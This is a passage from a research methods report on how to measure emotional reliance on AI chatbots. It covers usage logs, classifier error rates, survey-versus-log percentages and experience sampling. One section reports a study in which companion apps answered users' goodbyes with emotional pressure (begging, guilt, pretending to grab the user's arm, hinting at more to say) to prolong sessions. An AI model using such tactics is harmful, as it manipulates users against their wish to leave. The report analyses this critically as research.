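The first question allowed only one answer, so it missed people who came mainly for entertainment but also found companionship. The second may have led people to give answers that counted as companionship. According to the study's supplement, it asked for a few keywords and offered "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples, and "friend" counted as companionship.

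The third measure is very easy to meet because it takes only one companionable session. Donors shared about 20 sessions each on average, and if each session had just a 12% chance of being companionable, 92% of people with 20 sessions would have at least one. Zhang and colleagues also report that 47.8% of donors who had not chosen companionship as their main use had such a conversation. This is consistent with the 92.9% only if at least 86% of donors had chosen companionship, which is implausible when 11.8% of the full sample did. The 47.8% and 92.9% figures are probably based on different definitions.

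The logs were more useful for testing a link with well-being. Companionship use was associated with lower reported well-being whether it was measured by main use (coefficient −0.48), descriptions (−0.32) or the share of companionship sessions in the logs (−0.27). These coefficients aren't directly comparable, because the first two contrast groups of people and the third uses a proportion. The result from the logs makes it less likely that the link arises merely because unhappy people describe their chatbot use differently. It can't show whether companionship use lowers well-being or unhappy people seek more of it.

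Other survey findings did not hold in the logs. Among people who named companionship as their main use, the link with low well-being was stronger for more intensive users. The team found no clear evidence of this when they measured companionship from chats. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main use, but they did not have a larger share of companionship sessions. With only 237 donors, the study could have missed modest effects.

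The label "intensive" was based on a questionnaire. Two questions, meant to capture behaviour, asked about daily time and how many chatbots people felt at ease discussing private matters with. Five more asked about emotional connection and routine, such as whether the person would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available. The team used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed grouping of questions fits people's answers. Separating behaviour from connection fitted the answers better than treating them as one factor, but the two correlated at 0.88, so the team combined them into a single score.

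A correlation of 0.88 does not establish that time spent is a good stand-in for emotional connection, because people answered both sets of questions themselves, in one sitting, and feeling at ease discussing private matters is not purely behaviour. Recorded time could be much less closely related to connection. The combined score also hides the people who would be most useful for checking this, such as someone who spends three hours a day on adventure stories and wouldn't miss them.

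### Emotional words and attachment anxiety

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, surveyed 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 about their close relationships and obtained usable chat histories from 105 of them. They labelled 19,930 short messages by a simpler method, using a program to count words from set lists, such as "love" and "hurt".

People with more attachment anxiety, who worry about abandonment and want a lot of reassurance, used more emotional words. The correlation was 0.31, so attachment anxiety accounted for about 10% of the variation. Its correlation with the number of ChatGPT messages was only 0.05, which could easily be chance, so counting messages alone would have missed this difference.

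Attachment anxiety describes how people relate to partners, and an anxious person may not rely on ChatGPT at all. Of 100 sampled messages from highly anxious users, 59 were requests for homework or technical help and 13 were self-expression. Word lists also count requests such as "I'd love a shorter title" as emotional. The team kept only messages of fewer than 20 words, which removed pasted essays but probably also long messages in which someone describes a terrible day.

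### Candidate markers of reliance

Patterns of use might reveal reliance without anyone interpreting the text. Total time is the easiest to measure, and it is somewhat informative about groups. Phang and colleagues found that it predicted emotional engagement better than any other factor they examined. But an individual may use an AI heavily for reasons other than emotional reliance, such as writing a novel.

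Late-night use could mean that someone turns to a chatbot when they can't sleep and nobody else is awake, but the user could also be a nurse on night shifts or a father feeding a baby. Some use may only appear to be late at night, because a server that records universal time logs 10 p.m. in New York as 3 a.m. during winter. A change from someone's usual hours is better evidence of reliance than the hour itself, particularly if the late conversations are also the emotional ones.

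Returning to a chatbot after an upsetting event comes closest to the definition of emotional reliance. But a log usually shows the event only if the user mentions it. If a man has five arguments and tells his chatbot about the first but his brother about the other four, the log contains only the first, and he appears to turn to AI every time. To calculate how often he does, a researcher needs a separate record of the upsetting events in his life. People may also return for practical reasons. For example, a woman whose father has just gone into hospital may want to know what his medication does.

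Return times after an outage may help measure reliance because users didn't choose the interruption. Frequent users return sooner even if they never noticed the outage, so researchers should compare each person's return time with their own usual gaps between uses. If two people open ChatGPT at random moments, one every two hours on average and the other once a week, the first will return about two hours after service resumes and the second after about a week. Even with this comparison, a fast return might come from a student with an essay due, and a slow one from someone who found comfort in another chatbot in the meantime.

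Resuming use after trying to quit could show a loss of control, but in a log, an attempt to quit looks like any other gap. The user may have gone camping, finished a course or cancelled a subscription to save money. A final goodbye message before the gap suggests that the user meant to quit, but someone who left because of an irritating update may come back once the company fixes it. People who delete their accounts and later open new ones may not show up as returning users.

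### When the app prolongs the conversation

An app's design can also make sessions longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps responded to goodbyes. A language model played the user, chatted briefly and then said it was leaving, 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure to stay in 37.4% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

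The team then tested whether such replies keep people talking. In an experiment, 1,161 US adults each talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot built for the study and then said goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and the person could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
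| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Protests that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Replies were assigned at random, so the differences almost certainly came from the replies and not from people's emotional needs. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time or messages. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for the "one more thing", and anger led people to send more messages. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75.4% of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

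Many participants also stayed polite. One reassured a pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough". An affective classifier could easily flag this as affection, but the participant may have been trying to leave the conversation without being rude.

The participants were new to the chatbot, and the largest increase was 82 seconds on top of 15 minutes. Regular users may learn to ignore such tricks, or may be more susceptible to them. Still, an app that introduced these replies could record longer sessions and warmer language the next day, even if users needed it no more than before. For the same reason, differences in session length or language between apps may not reflect differences in need.

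### What the logs leave out

A log normally covers one service, so someone who leaves Replika for Claude appears to have stopped relying on AI. People can also have several accounts or share one with a partner. Even a complete record would not show how a person felt after closing the app, or whether the conversation replaced a call to a friend or an hour of television.

People who donate logs also differ from those who don't. In the Character.AI study, only 21% of respondents donated chats, despite a $20 bonus. The supplement's text describes donors as more intensive users, but in its regression table, each extra point on the intensity score went with about 43% lower odds of donating. People with higher well-being were also less likely to donate, while those who disclosed more to chatbots were more likely to. Donors could choose which conversations to share and remove sensitive passages,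 so the most revealing material may be missing even from their logs.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and adjusts the results accordingly. But their estimate used only gender, age, relationship status and how long people had been using chatbots. It left out intensity, self-disclosure and well-being, all of which were related to donating. The correction may therefore have missed much of the difference between donors and everyone else.

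Selection was far stronger in the study by Moore and colleagues, who recruited people reporting harm and kept only logs that showed signs of delusion. Their logs are useful for studying how such conversations unfold, but not for estimating how often ordinary users have them.

Companies don't have to rely on donated chats because they hold everyone's conversations, but they also decide who may study them. Phang and colleagues published their classifiers' instructions, which other researchers can use on their own data. But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the original analysis, and the team did not keep the conversations' contents for the study. Outsiders may also not know when a product has changed. The chats donated by Character.AI users went back as far as November 2022, and Zhang and colleagues had no access to the company's records of design or moderation changes. If the conversations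 had become more romantic over time, the researchers could not have told whether the users or the characters had changed.

Wider access to usage logs would also carry privacy risks. Among the Character.AI conversations in which people revealed the most about themselves, 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Removing names and addresses protects people only partly. Wang and colleagues point out that the way someone writes can hint at their psychological vulnerabilities, even when the subject is homework. Researchers who need only times and emotional labels could have participants' own computers produce them, without collecting the messages.

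## Comparing survey percentages with log percentages

In many surveys, a fifth or a quarter of people say they turn to chatbots for something emotional. Company figures from usage logs are mostly below 3%, and one is 0.15%. Most of these numbers can be true at once, because some are percentages of people and others are percentages of messages, and because "emotional use" can mean anything from asking for a joke to giving up one's friends.

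Rainie and Husser report the broadest survey figure. To find the 1,000 chatbot users described in earlier sections, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 US adults who use the internet. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) covers younger Americans. Two British surveys asked teenagers about mental health support: Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers*, and a school survey reported in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*.

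In the log research, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated system to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* highlights the share of conversations about relationships. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of attachment. Moore and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and a weekly figure for UK adults.

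| Share | Of what | What counts, and over what period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | US adults who use the internet | Any of seven purposes, from amusement to romantic chat, in the past six months | Rainie and Husser, May 2026 |
| 25% | 13- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales | Using a chatbot for mental health support in the past year | Youth Endowment Fund |
| 19.2% | 12- to 21-year-olds in the US | Having used a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | RAND, 2025 survey |
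| 8% | UK adults | Using AI for "emotional purposes" weekly | Cited by Moore and colleagues |
| 2.7% | Adolescents in England | Reporting AI as a source of mental health support | *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, 2025 survey |
| 2.9% | Conversations with Claude | Emotional support, advice or companionship | Cited by Moore and colleagues |
| 1.9% | ChatGPT messages | Relationships or personal reflection as the topic | United Nations University, from 2025 study |
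| 0.15% | ChatGPT users active in a given week | Possible heightened emotional attachment | OpenAI, October 2025 |
| 0.03% | ChatGPT messages | Possible heightened emotional attachment | OpenAI, October 2025 |

### Messages and people

Suppose 1,000 people each send a chatbot 100 messages in a month, and 2% of those 100,000 messages are emotional. Those 2,000 emotional messages could come from as few as 20 people or from all 1,000.

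| People who send emotional messages | Emotional messages from each | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 (everything they send) | 2% |
| 50 | 40 | 5% |
| 250 | 8 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 100% |

If 250 of these people said in a survey that they used the chatbot for emotional reasons, the survey figure would be 25% and the log figure would be 2%, and both would be correct.

The 1.9% is a share of messages, so it can't establish how most users treat ChatGPT. United Nations University takes it as evidence that most treat ChatGPT as a tool and not a friend, which may well be true. OpenAI's summary of the Chatterji study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives 700 million weekly users. With 2.5 billion messages a day, the average user sends about 25 a week, and 1.9% of that is roughly one message every two weeks. If the people who write about relationships or their inner lives each send five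 such messages a week, they make up nearly a tenth of weekly users.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages show signs of attachment. Assuming that both estimates cover the same week, if these users send an average number of messages, about one in five of their messages would show signs of attachment. If they send five times as many messages as average, it would be one in 25. In both cases, most of their messages would show no such signs.

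The 2.9% for Claude is a share of conversations, while the 1.9% for ChatGPT is a share of messages. A ninety-message conversation about a divorce counts once in the first and ninety times in the second, so the two figures don't show which chatbot people confide in more.

### Percentages of different groups

Two surveys that report the same percentage can also disagree if they measure different groups or uses. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review that estimated that about 27% of AI users use it for mental health support. Rainie and Husser's 27% is a share of all adults online, including those who never use AI, and it covers many more purposes. If half of adults online used AI, the review's figure would equal about 13.5% of all adults online.

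The RAND figure covers all young people, not only chatbot users, so it can be converted in the other direction, into a share of users. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, the source of the figure, cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 64% of 13- to 17-year-olds had ever used a chatbot. If that share held for RAND's wider age range, about 30% of young chatbot users would have asked for this kind of help.

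Some survey questions make it hard to tell which people a percentage describes. In a survey that Moore and colleagues cite, 42% of US teenagers said that they *or someone they knew* had had an AI companion over the past year. Suppose only 5% of teenagers had one, distributed at random, and each teenager knew the habits of ten others. About 43% could then truthfully answer yes, because 1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43.

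A small percentage of a very large group can still be a lot of people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplies 0.15% by more than 800 million weekly users and gets 1.2 million who may have an unhealthy bond with ChatGPT. OpenAI estimates that the same percentage of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It notes that some users show more than one type of risk, so the two groups combined could include anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 million people.

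### A week, six months or ever

RAND gives no time limit for its 19.2%, so the figure seems to include a girl who asked ChatGPT about exam nerves only once. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that 42.8% of the young people in that 19.2% sought mental health advice from chatbots at least monthly, and 5.8% did so daily or nearly so. Those are about 8% and 1% of everyone aged 12 to 21. A journalist could accurately report "nearly one in five" or "about one in ninety" from the same survey, depending on the frequency counted.

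Converting a weekly percentage into one for a longer period requires knowing whether the same people are counted each week. If the same 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed signs of attachment every week for six months, the six-month figure would also be 0.15%. If nobody showed them in more than one week, it would be 26 × 0.15%, or 3.9%. The actual figure is probably closer to 0.15%, since attachments tend to last, but OpenAI has not published how many of the same users are counted from week to week.

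The date of a survey also matters, because use is growing quickly. RAND's 19.2% was up from 13.1% in its earlier survey. AJMC dates the earlier figure to 2024, but *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, which reports on that survey, places it in February and March 2025. Some of the rise may also come from wording. The earlier question covered feeling "sad, angry, or nervous", while RAND's description of the later one adds "stressed", which many teenagers feel, especially during exams.

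### From amusement to attachment

In announcing its survey, Elon University (2026) said that 27% of US adults online have "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI. The questionnaire didn't require the interactions to be significant, so someone who had once asked ChatGPT for a humorous poem could qualify. Multiplying Rainie and Husser's results by 27% shows that the share falls quickly as the purpose becomes more personal.

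| Used AI in the past six months for | Share of the 1,000 | Share of all US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the seven purposes | 100% | 27% |
| Amusement or entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings or things on their mind | 32% | 9% |
| Companionship when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

People could choose several purposes, and the published totals don't show how many chose only amusement. At least 38% of the 1,000 people chose another purpose, so a definition that left out those who chose only amusement would include between 10% and 27% of adults online.

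Categories in logs can be just as broad. In OpenAI's summary of the Chatterji study, 11% of ChatGPT use counts as "Expressing", which is neither asking for information nor getting a task done and usually involves personal reflection, exploration or play. That figure is probably too high for the emotional share. Relationships and personal reflection make up 1.9% of messages, and games and role play another 0.4%, so most "Expressing" messages must be about something else. The emotional share could still be higher than 1.9%, because the study gave each message only one topic, and a question about coping with panic attacks could have been counted under health and self-care.

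OpenAI's 0.15% has a much higher threshold because the company looks for concerning patterns, such as exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. The widower described earlier, who talks to a companion app every evening without signs of harm, relies on AI emotionally but might not count. The 0.15% is therefore closer to an estimate of harmful attachment than of emotional reliance. Phang and colleagues make a similar distinction, defining "affective use" by its emotional purpose and measuring emotional dependence separately with a questionnaire.

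### When the thing being counted is rare

False positives outnumbered correct predictions in the earlier example of a little-used health service, and they can also outnumber the correct flags from a classifier that is nearly always right. Suppose that 0.15% of users are attached to a chatbot in this sense, and that a classifier flags 80% of them (its sensitivity). Its specificity is the share of the other users that it correctly leaves unflagged. Among a million users, 1,500 are attached and 998,500 are not.

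| Specificity | Attached users flagged | Other users flagged | Flags that are correct | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 1,200 | 100 | 92% | 0.13% |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 999 | 55% | 0.22% |
| 99% | 1,200 | 9,985 | 11% | 1.12% |

At 99% specificity, the classifier makes the problem look more than seven times as common as it is. For something that 27% of people do, 97% of its flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

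For a true rate p, sensitivity s and specificity c, the apparent rate is

q = s·p + (1 − c)·(1 − p).

Readers of a published figure know q and want p, so they need the formula the other way round:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

OpenAI's 0.15% is itself a measured rate. If it is simply the share of users that a classifier flagged, the classifier's specificity must be at least 99.85%, because otherwise false positives alone would exceed 0.15%. With a sensitivity of 80%, the true rate would be about 0.06% at a specificity of 99.9% and about 0.18% at 99.99%. If sensitivity were only 40%, the true rate at 99.99% specificity would be 0.35%.

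OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially. But in its announcement, it doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity behind the 0.15%, or say whether the figure corrects for errors. It does report that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether a user was attached.

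Checking a classifier for a rare condition takes a lot of reading. Reviewers can estimate how many flags are wrong by reading a few hundred flagged users' conversations, but they also have to look for the people the classifier missed. In the example above, it misses 300 attached users, about one in every 3,300 it leaves unflagged. Someone who read the conversations of 1,000 unflagged users would probably find no attached users and might conclude that the classifier missed nobody.

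Surveys have false positives too. If 1% of respondents tick boxes carelessly or as a joke, their answers hardly affect an estimate of 27% but could swamp an estimate of 0.15%.

### What conversion leaves unexplained

The results of the two British surveys of teenagers still differ widely, even though both surveys count people and cover overlapping ages and places. One found 25% using chatbots for mental health support, and the other found 2.7%. With nearly 11,000 and over 24,000 respondents, chance can't explain a ninefold gap.

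The researchers who reported the 2.7% figure suggest that question wording may explain the difference. Many surveys ask about AI use and list mental health support as one possible purpose, whereas theirs asked about mental health support and listed AI as one possible source. A boy who told a chatbot about his panic before a football match might say yes to the first kind of question but, when asked where he gets support, think only of his mum and the school counsellor. In the same survey, 92.1% of those who had used AI for support had also sought help elsewhere, so most of them had another source to name. The explanation is plausible, but until someone tests both kinds of question on the same group, neither figure is a safe estimate of how many English teenagers use AI for mental health support.

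Other survey results are hard to reconcile because the surveys differ in several ways. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that 40% of a sample of first-year applied psychology students had some experience of using chatbots for this purpose, and contrasts this with 5% of 428 US students in early 2024. Field of study, date and recruitment could all have contributed to the difference. Moore and colleagues cite one survey of US teenagers in which 13% reported using AI for emotional support, and another in which 52% reported regularly using it for companionship. Regular use for companionship is unlikely to be four times as common as any use for emotional support, unless "companionship" included a lot of entertainment.

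The gap between the attachment people report and what OpenAI detects is also unresolved. The 24% of Rainie and Husser's respondents who would miss personal conversations with AI "a lot" amount to about 6.5% of US adults online, while the highest six-month figure compatible with OpenAI's estimate is 3.9%. These figures don't contradict each other, because the populations and products differ and someone can expect to miss a chatbot without showing signs of harm in their messages. But for the same reasons, one figure can't be converted into the other.

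### Questions to ask of a percentage

- Does it count people, conversations or messages? A share of messages needs information about how they are spread across users before it says anything about people.
- Who is in the group? "AI users", "adults online" and "adults" can give very different percentages for the same number of people.
- What period does it cover, and do the same people reappear from week to week?
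- What is the least a person could do to be included? If the answer is "ask for a limerick", the figure says little about reliance.
- Did the survey ask how people use AI, or where they go for support?
- If a classifier produced the figure, what are its sensitivity and specificity for that particular label, and does the published rate correct for its errors?
- When did the researchers collect the data? RAND's figure rose by almost half between one survey and the next.

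## Asking people in the moment with experience sampling

In experience sampling, researchers ask people about their feelings and activities within minutes or hours, instead of a month later. Health researchers usually call this ecological momentary assessment. The results depend on when the questions arrive and who answers them.

### When to ask

A random schedule sends prompts at times people can't predict. *Sustained High‐Loneliness States in Persistent Depressive Disorder*, for example, used four prompts a day between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., at least 90 minutes apart. Random prompts give a fair sample of ordinary life, but they rarely arrive during brief events. If a man is awake for 16 hours and talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes, each prompt has about a 2% chance of landing during the conversation. Six prompts a day for two weeks would reach him mid-conversation once or twice. *Evaluation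 of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Stone, Schneider and Smyth, 2022) describes the same problem in studying arguments between spouses. Researchers can ask about the past two hours instead, which catches more conversations but relies a little more on memory.

An event-based schedule sends questions when something happens, such as the person closing a chat. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, Bouchan, Cardon and colleagues (2026) used fitness trackers to send questions after 20 minutes of sitting or five minutes of walking. A program could similarly send questions when it detects the end of a conversation with a chatbot. Asking then is the best way to learn whether people preferred AI to someone who was available, because they can still remember their options.

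However, prompts sent after chats, like usage logs, miss the times when someone was upset and did something else, so they can't show how often people turn to AI when upset. Random prompts that ask whether anything upsetting has happened in the past two hours would catch some of those times, so they suit this component better.

Prompts at fixed times work well for questions about a whole day or a known part of it. The Australian study protocol *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* schedules prompts for teenagers at 15:40, 17:40 and 20:00 about their most important online and in-person interactions of the previous two hours. Researchers studying reliance could ask people each morning whether they intend to stay off the chatbot and each evening whether they did, which would reveal failed attempts to cut down. Evening questions can also cover how much time people spent with others, although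 the answers alone can't show that AI took the place of other people.

Distress when AI is unavailable is the hardest component of emotional reliance to time questions for, because outages are rare. Researchers can prepare questions to send as soon as a service goes down, and can also ask participants every evening whether they wanted to use the chatbot that day but couldn't.

### Six questions for the end of a chat

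A questionnaire that arrives several times a day has to be short. This one would take about a minute:

1. *How did you feel just before you opened the chat?* (0 = very bad, 10 = very good)
2. *How do you feel now?* (same scale)
3. *Why did you open it?* (help with a task; I was upset or worried; I wanted company; I was bored or curious; another reason)
4. *Who else could you have talked to at that moment?* (someone who was with me; someone I could have called or messaged; nobody; I don't know)
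5. *What would you have done if no AI had been available?* (talked to someone; dealt with it alone; waited until it was back; something else; I don't know)
6. *How well would that have worked?* (0 = not at all, 10 = just as well)

The fourth question goes further than most studies of daily life. *Quality over quantity*, a study of autistic traits and social contact, asked people at each prompt who they were with, and distinguished familiar people from others. That measure would miss a friend who could be reached by phone, and it would count a man sitting next to a brother he has just quarrelled with as having company.

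The fifth question is still about a hypothetical choice, but it concerns a specific situation from a few minutes ago, so people have less to imagine than they would with a question about losing AI in general. If someone regularly answers that they were upset, that a friend was available and that they would have waited for the chatbot, those answers together are stronger evidence of reliance than any one of them alone.

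Mood may rise between the first two questions even if the chatbot didn't help, because people tend to seek comfort when they feel worst, and many would feel better 20 minutes later anyway. Researchers need to compare these conversations with times when the same person was equally upset but didn't open a chatbot, which is another reason to add random prompts.

### Why people remember feelings differently

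Health researchers have often compared momentary reports with later memories. In *Smartphone-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment of Pain in Older Adults*, Lukkahatai, Benjasirisan and colleagues (2026) studied 211 people aged 60 or over with chronic low back pain. They reported their pain in a phone app three times a day for 29 days, and once a week they also rated their pain over the past seven days. The table shows the first week's ratings, on scales from 0 to 10.

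| Measure | Average of app reports | Recalled for the week |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain | 4.81 | 6.45 |
| Average pain | 4.39 | 4.91 |
| Interference from pain | 3.93 | 2.82 |

Memory probably explains only part of the gap in the first row. The app figure averages each day's worst pain, while the recalled figure is for the worst pain of the whole week. Someone whose daily worsts were 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 8 would average 4.7 on the app and could correctly recall an 8. The second row is a fairer comparison, and it shows that people remembered about half a point more pain than they had reported. But they remembered pain interfering less with their lives than they had reported at the time, so recall errors went in both directions even within one study.

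One explanation is that the details of a feeling fade quickly. *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* describes a theory in which people can report a present feeling directly, but rely more on beliefs about what they are usually like when reporting a feeling from weeks ago. People also tend to give too much weight to intense and recent moments.

The length of the period a question covers can even change what the question means. Stone and colleagues cite research in which people asked about their anger over the past year thought of rare, intense episodes, while those asked about the past week thought of milder ones. Similarly, someone asked whether they turned to AI when upset may think of a break-up if the question covers this year, but of an irritating email if it covers the past two hours.

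Errors in remembered mood may also depend on how unhappy someone is. In a comparison described in *Tinnitus Measured in Everyday Life*, hospital patients with depression remembered seven of 13 symptoms as worse than they had reported at the time, and none as milder. People without depression remembered four as worse and four as milder. If unhappy chatbot users misremember in the same way as the patients, a questionnaire about the past month will exaggerate how much unhappier they are than everyone else.

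The opposite can happen too. *Current State and Future Directions of Technology-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment and Intervention* reports that in one study, people rated their depressive symptoms as more severe in a daily app than on a later paper questionnaire, possibly because stigma made them less willing to disclose symptoms on paper.

The gaps between remembered and momentary ratings are often small. In *Recall bias affects pain and depression assessment in multimorbidity*, a pilot study of 18 older adults, remembered symptoms were on average 0.18 standard deviations worse than momentary ones. Researchers also can't simply apply a correction from pain studies. *Real-time and recollected ratings of pain, mood, and fatigue in older adults* (Ho, Warren and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap for pain was related to how much a person's pain varied, but found no such pattern for mood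 or fatigue.

Remembered feelings are still worth measuring because they may guide what people do next. If a man remembers Tuesday's conversation as more soothing than he rated it at the time, that memory may be why he goes back on Friday.

### Comparing a person's days and comparing people

With repeated reports, researchers can separate two questions that a single survey mixes together. One is whether a person feels different on days when they use AI more than usual (the within-person association). The other is whether people who use AI more in general feel different from people who use it less (the between-person association). A standard model estimates both:

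mood on a day = person's baseline + b1 × (that day's use − person's average use) + b2 × person's average use.

The coefficient b1 describes the within-person association, and b2 describes the between-person one. The baseline is the part of a person's usual mood that their average use doesn't account for.

The invented data below use loneliness, on a scale from 0 to 10, in place of mood. Each cell gives minutes of chatbot use followed by that day's loneliness score.

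| Person | Light day | Usual day | Heavy day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 min, 3 | 10 min, 2 | 20 min, 1 |
| B | 20 min, 5 | 30 min, 4 | 40 min, 3 |
| C | 40 min, 7 | 50 min, 6 | 60 min, 5 |

Each person is one point less lonely for every ten minutes of use above their own average, so b1 is −0.1 per minute. But a person whose average is ten minutes higher than another's is one point *more* lonely, so b2 is +0.1 per minute. All three people have a baseline of 1. For example, C's predicted loneliness on a heavy day is 1 − 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.

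If a researcher fitted a single line through all nine days, ignoring which person each day came from, the slope would be +0.06. That would suggest that people are lonelier on days when they use AI more, which is false for all three people.

Neither coefficient establishes a cause. C may use AI more because she is lonely, or be lonelier because she uses AI, or both may result from a recent move to a new city. Comparing her with herself rules out the move as an explanation for b1 if its effects are the same every day, but not things that change daily. For example, she may have more time for both friends and chatbots on days off.

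Neither coefficient measures reliance. C might feel just as much better after calling her sister, in which case the chatbot would be easy to replace. The coefficient b1 can also be misleading about the people who most clearly turn to AI when upset. Suppose a man's loneliness is 8 on bad evenings and 3 on good ones. He opens a chatbot only on bad evenings, and it lowers his loneliness to 6. If researchers ask him at bedtime, he reports 6 on days of use and 3 on other days. His use appears to go with more loneliness, even though every conversation made him less lonely.

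Asking people several times a day makes it easier to separate the effect of loneliness on chatting with an AI from the effect of chatting on loneliness. Researchers can test whether loneliness at 6 p.m. predicts a chat before 9 p.m., and whether people who chat are less lonely at 9 p.m. than on evenings when they were just as lonely at 6 p.m. but didn't chat. An event between the two surveys, such as a friend cancelling dinner, could still explain both the chat and the later mood.

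The two associations differed in a study of phone use. For *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students*, Bradley and Howard (2023) followed 187 students in Canada for up to 12 weeks in autumn 2020. Each week the students answered questions about stress and mood and uploaded screenshots of their iPhones' usage records. Using the phone more than usual in a week did not predict a student's mood at the end of that week. However, students who used their phones more in general reported slightly worse moods. Bradley and Howard suggest this may reflect problems in the students' offline lives.

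A single survey could have found the second result and missed the first. But the students supplied an average of only about five weekly reports each, and the 35 who took part just once contributed nothing to the within-person estimate. Weekly totals could also hide mood changes that last an hour.

### Studies of chatbot use so far

Few researchers have used experience sampling to study emotional reliance on chatbots. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* lists this kind of measurement as a priority for future research on young people. The deactivation experiment mentioned earlier, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), included eleven daily surveys about mood and socialising, but it did not study emotional reliance.

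In the most relevant study, *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a role-play platform modelled on Character.AI and asked 102 people who had used such companions before to chat on it every day for a week. Participants rated their mood with emojis when they logged in, after five minutes of chatting and after ten. They also completed a depression questionnaire before the week, at its end, and after another week without the platform.

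Mood tended to rise during the sessions. Deng and colleagues divided participants into four groups by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety, and the rise was statistically clear in three of them. It was strongest in the "mild distress" group and weakest in the group with mainly social anxiety, where it could have been due to chance. But the study didn't assign anyone to spend ten minutes doing something else, so it can't show how much of the rise was due to the chatbot.

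Deng and colleagues also conclude that short-term relief can mask longer-term deterioration, but their evidence is weak. They report that depression in the mild distress group, which had only ten members, fell during the week of use and rose significantly afterwards (test statistic Z = 1.05, p = 0.040). These figures don't match, because a Z of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, and chance could easily produce such a result. The depression questionnaire's standard wording also covers the past two weeks, so answers at the end of the second week would partly describe the week of use.

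The study collected 2,142 mood ratings, exactly the number expected if all 102 people answered three times a day for seven days. The data are unusually complete, probably because the questions appeared inside an app that participants had agreed to use. Because the researchers told people to chat every day, the data can't show whether they would have turned to the app when upset. The ratings also stopped after ten minutes of chatting, so they don't show how people felt an hour later.

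Diary studies have followed people's own choices more closely. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) asked people who used AI for emotional support at least weekly to fill in a form after each such conversation for two weeks. Participants reported why they had chosen AI in that situation, why they ended the chat and how they felt afterwards. Of the 32 people who started, 24 finished, supplying 92 entries. All 24 mentioned convenience as a reason for using AI, and many valued being able to chat at any time, including when no human support was available.

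That is fewer than four entries each, and the study required at least three. Some people may have had only three or four emotional conversations, while others may have stopped once they met the minimum, so the entries can't be used to estimate how often people sought support. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) used a similar diary with eight people for four weeks. Studies this small are useful for learning what to ask, but not for reliably estimating how use and mood change together.

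### Missed prompts

Bouchan and colleagues sent 50,552 short surveys to 626 adults in four European countries, and the average participant answered 63.4% of those they received. They cite a review of 477 articles in which the average was 79%. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* found nearly the same average, 78.6%, across 23 studies, but estimated that the rate in a new study could plausibly be from 49% to 93%. In the back pain study, people answered only 44.8% of prompts, and 54% stopped taking part before the end. A pilot with 18 people had achieved 87%, so a high response rate in a pilot does not guarantee one in the full study.

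Even with a high response rate, results can be seriously wrong if people skip prompts when they are upset. Suppose a woman is upset at 20 of 100 prompts. If she answers half of those and 90% of the rest, she gives 10 answers while upset and 72 while not. Her response rate is 82%, which is better than average, but she appears to be upset 12% of the time instead of 20%. People absorbed in a long conversation with an AI companion may also ignore prompts, in which case the data will understate heavy use too.

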